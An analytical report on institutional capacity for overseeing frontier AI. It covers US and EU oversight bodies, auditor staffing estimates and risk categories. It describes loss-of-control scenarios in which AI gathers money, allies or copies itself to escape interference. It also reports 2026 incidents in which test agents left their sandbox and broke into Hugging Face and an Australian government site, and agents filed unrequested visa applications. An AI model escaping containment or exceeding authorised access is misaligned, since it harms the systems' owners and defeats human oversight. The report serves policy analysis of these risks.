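# Institutional Capacity, Concentrated Technology Power and the Risks of Advanced AI

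## The question, the actors and the risks

General AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Much of the debate about its dangers is about whether engineers can make such a system do what people want, but part of it is about government. Some writers argue that public institutions are too weak, and large technology firms too influential in politics, for general AI to be developed safely. If they are right, it might help for governments to get better at overseeing AI, or for general AI to arrive later and improve more slowly. It is far from obvious which would do more good.

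### General AI and the firms that build towards it

The definition requires breadth. A program that beats every human at chess does not meet it, because chess is a small part of cognitive work. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same standard when it described companies racing to create generalist systems "that match or exceed human abilities in most cognitive work". Its 25 authors thought that the AI of 2024 still lacked important capabilities, but they asked readers to take seriously the possibility that highly powerful generalist AI would come within that decade or the next.

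The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists a dozen names for advanced AI, including "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the US government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. A federal document about "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot on a government website.

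A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026, five American firms arguably qualify: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. The first three all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The lead changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that month on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests.

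How far Chinese developers trail depends on the measure. On Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the overall top ten for the week of 16 to 22 November. The best Chinese entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked 22nd, 39 points below the leader, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons, which is a modest gap. In a separate ranking for building web interfaces, OpenAI had four models in the top ten and the Chinese firm Alibaba had one. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi make up most of the Chinese field behind Alibaba and Moonshot. Votes measure what users like, so they are weak evidence about dangerous capability, but few firms rank near the top of either list.

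### The public bodies that oversee them

In the United States, a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is responsible for testing new models. It had no permanent leader in November 2026, and its budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. It ranks below the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. President Trump created the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, as MeriTalk reported in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

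The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, while national authorities handle most other uses of AI. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation but has no statutory power to block a release. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which also polices online content, requires providers of public generative AI services to register them, and several ministries also regulate AI.

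American oversight of frontier developers rests mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026 six firms signed a one-page White House accord: the five American developers above and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. They agreed to run internal controls on their models, set up an internal team to check those controls, and accept outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the approach "self-policing". Under dates the firms accepted at a meeting in December, each is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and will "aim to" have a committee of its own board review compliance by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because each firm picks its own auditor and the committee belongs to its board, outsiders will learn only what the firms and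 the White House choose to publish. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

Binding federal law may still come. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and members are drafting bills on frontier AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought the states might move faster.

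### Four kinds of danger

People who call AI dangerous can mean different things, and an overseer that helps with one danger may do nothing about another. Four kinds of danger are relevant to this report.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons why a well-meaning developer might build such a system. Training pushes a system to raise a score, and the score usually fails to capture everything the designers want. Training examples also never cover every situation, so the system may pursue unwanted goals in a new one. A capable system with the wrong goals could then gather money, win human allies or copy itself to other servers to avoid interference. People could also lose control gradually and without a struggle, as firms and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI and cut back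 on human checking because rivals who do so are faster and cheaper. Governance might address loss of control by requiring a developer to present a safety case before it takes a risky step. A safety case is a structured argument that the risks stay within set limits, based on claims that evidence could refute.

Misuse means that someone outside the developer uses its AI to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The same capabilities are often useful for defence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing, PYMNTS reported, and OpenAI restricted the model to approved security customers. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, and only organisations that pass its checks can buy the form with fewer safeguards. Governance might address misuse by setting rules on who may use such capabilities and how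 well developers must guard their models against theft, which these two firms decided for themselves.

A seizure of power occurs when the people who control powerful AI use it to take or entrench power that nobody gave them. They might be a company's executives, a faction within a government, or the government itself. AI could make mass surveillance and manipulation cheap, and it could do work for which a would-be autocrat once needed thousands of willing officials. Courts, legislatures and auditors might reduce this danger by keeping any one group from commanding such systems in secret. But a powerful state could itself carry out the seizure, so strengthening the government does not necessarily make a country safer.

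The last kind is accidents from hasty deployment. A firm releases a system, or connects it to the outside world, before understanding how it will behave, and harm follows without a malicious user or a lasting loss of control. A mild case came to light in 2026, when Anthropic's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Governance might help prevent accidents through tests before release and compulsory incident reports. The reports would let other firms fix a fault before they repeat it.

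These categories of risk overlap. An AI agent that files visa forms without being asked is both an accident and a small failure of control. Solving the problem of control could make it easier to seize power with AI, because a usurper needs systems that obey. The list omits mass unemployment and war between great powers, which appear in many catalogues of AI risk, because the first defence against them is welfare policy and diplomacy more than oversight of AI developers.

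### Aguirre's statement and the three claims inside it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* of *Keep The Future Human*, he wrote that a handful of massive private companies are racing each other to build general AI, with little meaningful regulation and in a society with "increasingly weak and even dysfunctional core institutions". He also cited high geopolitical tension and low international coordination. These conditions are part of his case for stopping, and the chapter concludes that humanity must not build general AI under present circumstances.

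The part about companies holds up well at the end of 2026. The part about regulation needs some qualification, since the EU has a binding law, the AI Act. Aguirre acknowledged that the Act is significant but objected that it would not directly prevent anyone from developing or releasing a dangerous system, especially in the United States.

The part of Aguirre's argument about institutions has the least support. His evidence is a Gallup poll showing that Americans' trust in public institutions has fallen since 2000, along with a milder and more varied decline in Europe. He conceded that distrust does not strictly show dysfunction, but called it both an indication and a cause. Even this may overstate the link, because trust is a public attitude, whereas institutional capacity is a public body's ability to find out what is happening, decide, and make its decisions effective. People can dislike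 a competent tax office. A general decline in trust is also weak evidence about AI oversight, where the institutions are so new that "increasingly weak" can hardly describe them. The American testing centre, for example, began only under President Biden. AP's finding that the centre had stopped publishing its research supports Aguirre's point better than the poll does.

His statement runs three causal claims together, and each could be true while the others are false.

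The first claim is that weak institutions raise the danger. It is true if fewer disasters would happen with the same companies building the same systems on the same dates, but under public bodies that could see what the companies were doing and stop them. Aguirre himself limited the claim. He argued that safety standards might make AI systems safer, but doubted that regulation would prevent governments from using AI for surveillance and weapons. For the international race, he described an institution that does not exist, one that the rival powers would trust to develop general AI on everyone's behalf.

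The second claim is that corporate power raises the danger. The comparison here holds public bodies fixed and varies the number of firms, their share of the world's computing power, money and talent, and their influence over politicians. Corporate power could raise the danger in two ways. A few executives might make reckless or self-serving choices because they have the power to. Or the firms might use their influence to keep regulators weak. In that case, corporate power does its damage through the institutions in the first claim, and anyone who gives both claims full weight counts some of the same harm twice. Aguirre's sentence also doesn't mention that race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead, requires rivals. A world with a single developer would have more concentrated power and perhaps less racing.

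The third claim is that the timing is bad. Aguirre wrote that society is not ready and that people might adapt to some of these changes "only with much more time". The time available depends on when somebody first builds general AI and how quickly capability rises once it is near or past the dangerous range. A late arrival with a sudden jump could leave less time to react than an early arrival with a slow climb. Ten more years would help only if somebody used them to do safety research or build competent public bodies.

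*Advanced AI governance* divides the field in much the same way. It distinguishes technical parameters, such as when advanced AI will arrive and by what path, deployment parameters, which concern who will build it, and governance parameters, which concern when and how public intervention can work. Evidence about one is seldom evidence about another. A study of lobbying, for example, bears on the second claim but not the third.

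### Causes and binding constraints

Even if all three claims are true, what to do first is still an open question, because a cause of a problem is not necessarily the binding constraint on solving it. The binding constraint is the shortage whose relief would improve the outcome most for a given effort.

A house costs too much to heat because the roof has thin insulation, the windows are old and the winter is cold. The owner has £600, which would save £200 a year if spent on the roof, or £20 a year if spent on replacing one window. The roof is therefore the binding constraint, even though the windows also raise the bill and a visitor who felt the draught might blame them first. The cold may be the biggest cause, but no amount of money will change it. Once the roof is done, the windows may be the next thing worth fixing.

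Writers on AI often show that regulators lack staff and conclude that the world most needs more staff, or show that progress is fast and conclude that everything depends on slowing it. Neither conclusion follows without some estimate of each remedy's benefits and drawbacks. The two remedies also depend on each other, since slowing AI would give governments time to build competent regulators, but governments would already need considerable competence to slow it.

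The questions to settle are these:

- How much institutional capacity do public bodies have for AI, and how would anyone measure it?
- Does a shortage of that capacity make the development of general AI more dangerous, and through which of the four kinds of danger?
- Does the concentration of AI development in a few firms raise the risk, lower it, or do both by different routes?
- How do these firms influence policy, and at what point does influence become capture, so that rules serve the industry at the public's expense?
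- Would a later arrival date or a slower pace make a good outcome more likely?
- How fast can governments build the capacity to oversee AI?
- If effort is scarce, should it go first to better institutions or to more time?

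## What institutional capacity is and how much of it exists for AI

A government can be entitled to do something and still be unable to do it. The sociologist Michael Mann built a theory of the state around this gap in *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984). He distinguished despotic power, the range of actions rulers can take without negotiating with the rest of society, from infrastructural power, the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. An ancient emperor could order the death of anyone within reach of his guards, but he knew little about most of his subjects and could get few of them to do anything. A modern democracy cannot execute people on a whim, but it knows what most of them earn and takes tax from their wages before they are paid.

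Institutional capacity is roughly infrastructural power on the scale of a single public body. Mann's distinction also separates the fear that officials will use AI to seize power, which is about too much despotic power, from the fear that regulators will fall behind AI developers, which is about too little infrastructural power. A government could have both problems at once.

In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama asked how to measure governance. He separated capacity, the resources and professional skill of officials, from autonomy, their freedom from detailed instructions by politicians. He was reluctant to judge a government by results such as health or literacy, because those depend on much besides government. He argued that officials need enough autonomy to use their judgement, but not so much that they answer to nobody. The best amount depends on capacity,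 since a skilled civil service can use discretion well while a corrupt or untrained one needs tighter rules.

### What capacity does not include

Writers on AI often conflate capacity with legal authority, which is what the law permits a public body to demand or forbid. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, wrote that governments lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently. In the EU, the claim about legal authority has been out of date since August 2026, but the claims about computing power and expertise may still be true. Governments can buy computers and perhaps hire experts, but only legislation can give them a right to inspect. The UK's AI Security Institute is well funded but still cannot block a model's release.

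Independence is a body's freedom from direction by politicians or the firms it oversees, which makes it slightly broader than Fukuyama's autonomy. A testing centre that produces excellent findings has capacity, but it lacks independence if a minister can suppress them. Political will is the readiness of people in office to use the capacity and authority they have. A regulator with good evidence and clear authority to fine a firm may not do so because the politicians it answers to fear a trade dispute.

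The size of a government is a poor guide to its institutional capacity for AI. A state can spend half of national income on pensions and hospitals without employing anyone who can test an AI model.

### Five parts of capacity for AI

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of who should audit advanced AI, lists three kinds of resource that an auditor needs: staff and money, competence, and access to information. A public body that must act on an audit's findings also needs speed and a means of enforcement. For AI, institutional capacity can usefully be divided into information, expertise, access to models, speed and enforcement.

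Information is knowledge of what developers are building and what has gone wrong. Two possible measures of it are the delay before a regulator learns of a serious event and the share of such events it hears about before the press does. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An investigator could ask each overseer when it first heard of the break-in and from whom.

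The number of technical staff is an obvious but crude measure of a body's expertise. It is more informative alongside their share of all staff, which Stein and colleagues put above 70% in the teams that audit medical devices for the US Food and Drug Administration. A more direct test would be to give a body's evaluators a model with planted flaws and count how many they find. Staff turnover and the time it takes to fill a vacancy also help indicate whether expertise will last.

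Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access lies in between. Stein and colleagues thought that thorough tests for dangerous behaviour might require more than black-box access. To measure access, one could record its level, the number of days available before release, and whether the evaluator has a right to it or needs the developer's permission.

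Institutional capacity depends partly on how fast an institution works relative to the industry. If an evaluation takes six months and the developer replaces the model after three, the findings are about a product that people may no longer use. The natural measure is the time from the start of a test to a usable decision, divided by the time between major model releases.

Enforcement is the hardest part to measure. A count of fines is ambiguous, because a regulator that never fines anyone may be timid or may oversee firms that obey the rules. Once a regulator has issued orders, the share that firms obey and the time they take to comply are more informative. Enforcement capacity is close to legal authority, but authority is permission to fine a firm, while enforcement capacity is the lawyers and evidence needed for the fine to survive an appeal. A body without authority to give orders may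 still have some leverage if developers want its approval.

Adding these five measures into one score would be a mistake, because the weakest often limits overall capacity and a total would hide it. For example, excellent evaluators without access to models find out very little, even if their institution hires more lawyers.

### The American testing centre

The centre now known as CAISSI is a difficult case for the definition because it has good access to models but little else. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described it as a technical body with $10 million, around a dozen staff and no regulatory powers. Early in President Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It took its present name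 in autumn 2026, when "super intelligence" became the official term.

Under each name, it has tested models that developers chose to share. Its scientists examine unreleased systems and work with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called the testing sophisticated, although his company is among those tested.

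The centre's funding has hardly changed. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, then withdrew that proposal too.

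The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took over, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. Since then Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, has also served as acting director.

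By June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre went on testing models internally, Hindustan Times reported, so the halt did little direct damage to its capacity to assess them. But the halt showed how little independence the centre had, and it cut Congress and outside researchers off from the findings. It may also damage capacity indirectly, because outsiders can no longer catch the centre's mistakes and scientists who want to publish may prefer to work elsewhere. A detailed account of how well a model hacks could help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep some results secret but does not obviously justify withholding every report.

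In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story run by ABC News, said that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. Critics fear the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

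The argument about prominence is fairly strong. The centre cannot order a developer to do anything, so its findings matter only if they reach someone who can. They may do so sooner if the centre reports to the White House than if its reports pass through the Commerce Department. The argument about money is weaker. Congress sets the appropriation, and the increase under discussion came from a House committee months before the move. In November the allocation was still $10 million, although the president could ask Congress for more or lend the centre staff from other agencies.

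However, the centre depends on its credibility more than most regulators do, because it can only publish or pass on its findings. If people stop believing them, it has very little influence left, whereas a regulator that can impose fines still has some power over firms when people doubt its neutrality. The lack of a written chain of command makes this worse, because Congress cannot easily tell who decided to soften or withhold a finding. Formal rules that let the centre brief the president directly and publish on a fixed schedule would keep most of the advantage of closeness with less loss of independence.

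### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the legal authority that the American centre lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It may interview a company's employees during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). The makers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, which expressly include loss of control.

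Few people are available to use these powers on the most capable models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a Commission official who put the office's total staff at about 145, and an AI researcher's estimate that only around 35 of them supervise the most powerful models and that the job would probably take more than 150. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. AP reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These 38 may be largely the same people or a second group of similar size, so the frontier team had somewhere between 35 and 75 members in the summer of 2026. Hiring has been slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales cannot match industry salaries.

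The office first used its powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information to two groups of companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked one group about model safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name these companies, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other group consisted of more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

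The AI Office titled its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models "Simple request for information." In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler warned companies not to take that title at face value. It could mislead them because companies may ignore a "simple" request about some other kinds of AI system. According to Mondaq, for general-purpose models the Commission can require documents and can evaluate a model itself if the answers fall short.

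These requests appear to be the only formal use of the new powers so far. They show that the office was willing to act within a month of being able to, but they are a weak test of its capacity. A few dozen people can write to 30 companies, but it is much harder for them to check the safety documents of several frontier developers, run tests that might prove a claim false, and defend the resulting fine in court against a company with a far larger legal budget.

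The small team also has to choose which dangers to investigate. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those make headlines. The choice matters more with a staff of 35 than it would with several hundred, because a serious investigation of one danger may leave nobody to work on another.

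Regulators may lack political will as much as they lack staff. According to Soares, a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers, while researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early and with confidence. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a very big price, a threat that a regulator would face even with 500 evaluators.

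### How many people would be enough

In 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff a public auditor of advanced AI would need. For established American regulators, they divided the number of staff who inspect or audit by the revenue of the regulated industry. They then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the revenue of the American advanced AI industry at the time. In aviation, for example, they counted 1,822 auditing staff for $63 billion of revenue, or about 29 per billion dollars. An AI auditor on the same scale would need about 720 people, and they reported a range around that number.

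| What the regulator audits | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | 2024 estimate for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 11 | 13.58 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.19 | under 30 |

One paper argues that advanced AI most resembles the industries where public bodies do the auditing themselves, because its risks are severe and uncertain and a few firms dominate. It therefore concludes that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditors.

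The nuclear figure deserves little weight because it uses revenue from cybersecurity products for nuclear plants, a $0.36 billion market, rather than from the whole nuclear power industry. This makes the ratio very large. The ratio also appears to be miscalculated, since 36 people divided by $0.36 billion is 100 per billion, not 66.67. The corrected ratio would imply 2,500 AI auditors. Without the nuclear row, the estimates based on regulators that audit directly range from 100 to 900.

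Revenue is a doubtful guide to how many auditors AI needs. If AI companies doubled their prices and sold just as much, the method would double the estimate of auditors needed to test the same models. Stein and colleagues acknowledged that the size of the industry need not match the demand for audits and called their figures a first, simplistic estimate. Some of the staff counts also rest on guesses, such as the assumption that one aviation division splits its staff equally among three tasks. The study did not measure whether the older regulators do their jobs well, so copying their staffing levels could reproduce a shortage. Chatham House compared regulators' budgets with the $527 billion of capital spending expected from the largest cloud companies in 2026. That comparison is even less useful, because much of the money pays for data centres, which a regulator does not need to match.

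In the same study, Stein and colleagues also used a method that doesn't rely on revenue. They asked experts at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people each kind of test would take, and 11 replied. Four of the most demanding tests, including attempts by specialists to get dangerous knowledge out of a model, would each take 10 to 100 people a month if the risks were high. Together, the four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model, or about 3 to 33 people working for a year. A body that tested ten major models a year would need roughly 33 to 333 evaluators, plus managers, lawyers and security staff. So the EU's team might be just large enough if the lowest estimates are right.

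These estimates date from 2024 and the field has changed a lot since, but present staffing looks low by nearly all of them. Even the medical-device figure, the lowest of the close comparisons, is above the highest count of the EU's frontier team. The American centre's dozen staff in 2024 fell short by a factor of at least eight. It may employ more people now, but its $10 million budget limits how many. If each employee costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, that budget pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing.

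Private auditors could fill some of the gap. Stein and colleagues propose letting these auditors check companies' internal procedures and run standard black-box tests under public supervision, while public bodies run the most sensitive tests. Government would then need fewer evaluators, but they would have to be just as skilled, because they would need to tell good private audits from bad ones.

### International bodies

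No international body can make a frontier developer do anything. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, which can inform governments and bring them together. But the UN generally cannot override member states on technology. Chatham House found that it also lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up, and that spending cuts are making this worse. Because the UN usually decides by consensus, its agreements tend to be limited to what the most reluctant government will accept.

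The main problem is that states have not granted the authority, and more staff would not solve that. According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to constrain its own AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept checks that would show outsiders its models' confidential weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) or its developers' training methods. An international inspector would probably need some of that access.

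Chatham House expects that a lasting system may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing has become clearly worse than cooperating. If that is right, there is still a case for training inspectors and developing inspection methods now, because governments could not train people to enforce a treaty in the few weeks it can take to sign one after a disaster.

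## Do weak institutions make AI development more dangerous?

The shortage of AI evaluators in Brussels and Washington matters only if more of them would prevent some harm. The usual argument that they would runs as follows:

1. Developers do not bear the full cost of a disaster that their AI causes, so they take too little care.
2. An outside body can correct this if it can detect a danger, decide what to do about it and enforce the decision.
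3. A weak public body fails at one or more of these steps.
4. Therefore weak public bodies raise the risk of disaster.

A developer might take too little care because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could run a $20 million test that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The test would prevent $100 million of expected harm to the world but save the company only $10 million on average, so a manager who looks only at the company's money would skip it. Some executives care about more than money, and the worst disasters would kill them too, so the example may overstate their carelessness. It also leaves out the pressure to race competitors, which makes the problem worse.

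The second premise is hard for a regulator to satisfy, because success at one step does not make up for failure at another. A regulator that detects 80% of dangers, decides correctly on 80% of those and enforces 80% of those decisions corrects only about half of all dangers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

The argument's conclusion follows only if nobody else does the regulator's job and a stronger public body would prevent more harm than it causes. Most of the serious objections are to these unstated assumptions.

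### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to any technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

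The semi-anarchic default condition roughly describes how the world works now. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Countries cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The limits on policing and on global governance are both shortages of institutional capacity.

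Bostrom's main example is a version of history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this could try to ban physics or confiscate all the glass, but people would probably still destroy cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The institutions are the same in both histories, so whether an institution is too weak depends on the technology it has to deal with. A government that coped well with nuclear materials might still fail with AI.

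Bostrom considered the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The urn metaphor is also slightly misleading because it makes discoveries look random. Governments and companies choose what research to fund and can sometimes develop a defence before the corresponding weapon.

Bostrom thought that only real-time surveillance of the whole world would give general protection against the worst black balls. Overseeing frontier developers should take much less. He suggested that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else would need their own machine. Frontier AI is already somewhat similar, since a handful of companies train the most capable models and most customers rent access to them. This concentration may not last. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier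 Artificial Intelligence*, expected any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. An overseer that can keep up with five developers now might have to watch hundreds of organisations a few years later, all with the capabilities those five have today.

### When the state is the danger

Bostrom's history of the bomb also weakens the case for a stronger state. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, later joined Albert Einstein in warning President Roosevelt. The American government understood the warning, decided what to do and acted very effectively, launching the Manhattan Project to build the weapon as fast as possible. Many of the scientists had justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept going after Germany's defeat. A government might well react the same way if its own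 testers reported that general AI was within reach.

Strong states could also turn AI on their own citizens. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) build on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the state and society keep each other in check. General AI could push a country out of this corridor in either direction. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI for surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy and its ability to govern because AI has given private groups so much power.

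Part of the danger comes from inside government agencies. Bullock and colleagues expected AI to take over decisions that now depend on officials' judgement. Officials with discretion can refuse or quietly soften a cruel order, and a country loses that protection when it automates their decisions. Their remedies include human oversight of automated decisions, privacy-protecting technology, and new ways for citizens to take part in government. In their account, a state that is too weak also ends a free society, so they do not conclude that weak states are safer.

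I think the best reply to this objection is that a state can strengthen one kind of capacity without strengthening every other kind.

A government can inspect five AI companies without reading citizens' messages. But some of the skills overlap, since an intelligence agency would also like to use people who can measure how well a model hacks. The claim that weak institutions raise the danger is therefore most convincing for accidents, misuse and loss of control. For a seizure of power, it applies mainly to weakness in the institutions that restrain a government, such as courts and legislatures.

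### Who found out in 2026, and when

In two incidents in 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered outside computer systems without permission. These incidents help show whether anyone would detect a dangerous event in time.

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, reconstructs the break-in at Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent tried to leave its isolated test environment around 9 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it. OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, and the two companies first discussed the matter around 20 July. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Reuters gave no date on which OpenAI itself informed a government agency. An OpenAI spokeswoman said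 the story contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since at least 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers thought the activity went beyond what its August report described. The company has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

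The other incident involved a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts about it in parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged them by date. The agent got into the site early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after a review of past tests. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

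Staff opened the email the next afternoon, a Friday. They began checking it on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the site offline that evening. The responsible minister's advisers learned of the weakness on 17 September, and the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. The prime minister told the public later that month.

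| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics site |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim notices unaided | By 16 July | Never |
| OpenAI notices | 18–19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | Around 20 July | 10 September |
| Government first knows | By around 20 July, from Hugging Face | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| Public first knows | 16 July | Late September |

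In the Medicare case, 92 days passed between the break-in and the day the prime minister's office heard of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and at least another 29 to email the government, which took the remaining nine. A bigger AI Safety Institute could have shortened only those nine days, unless it had also been watching government websites for intruders. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

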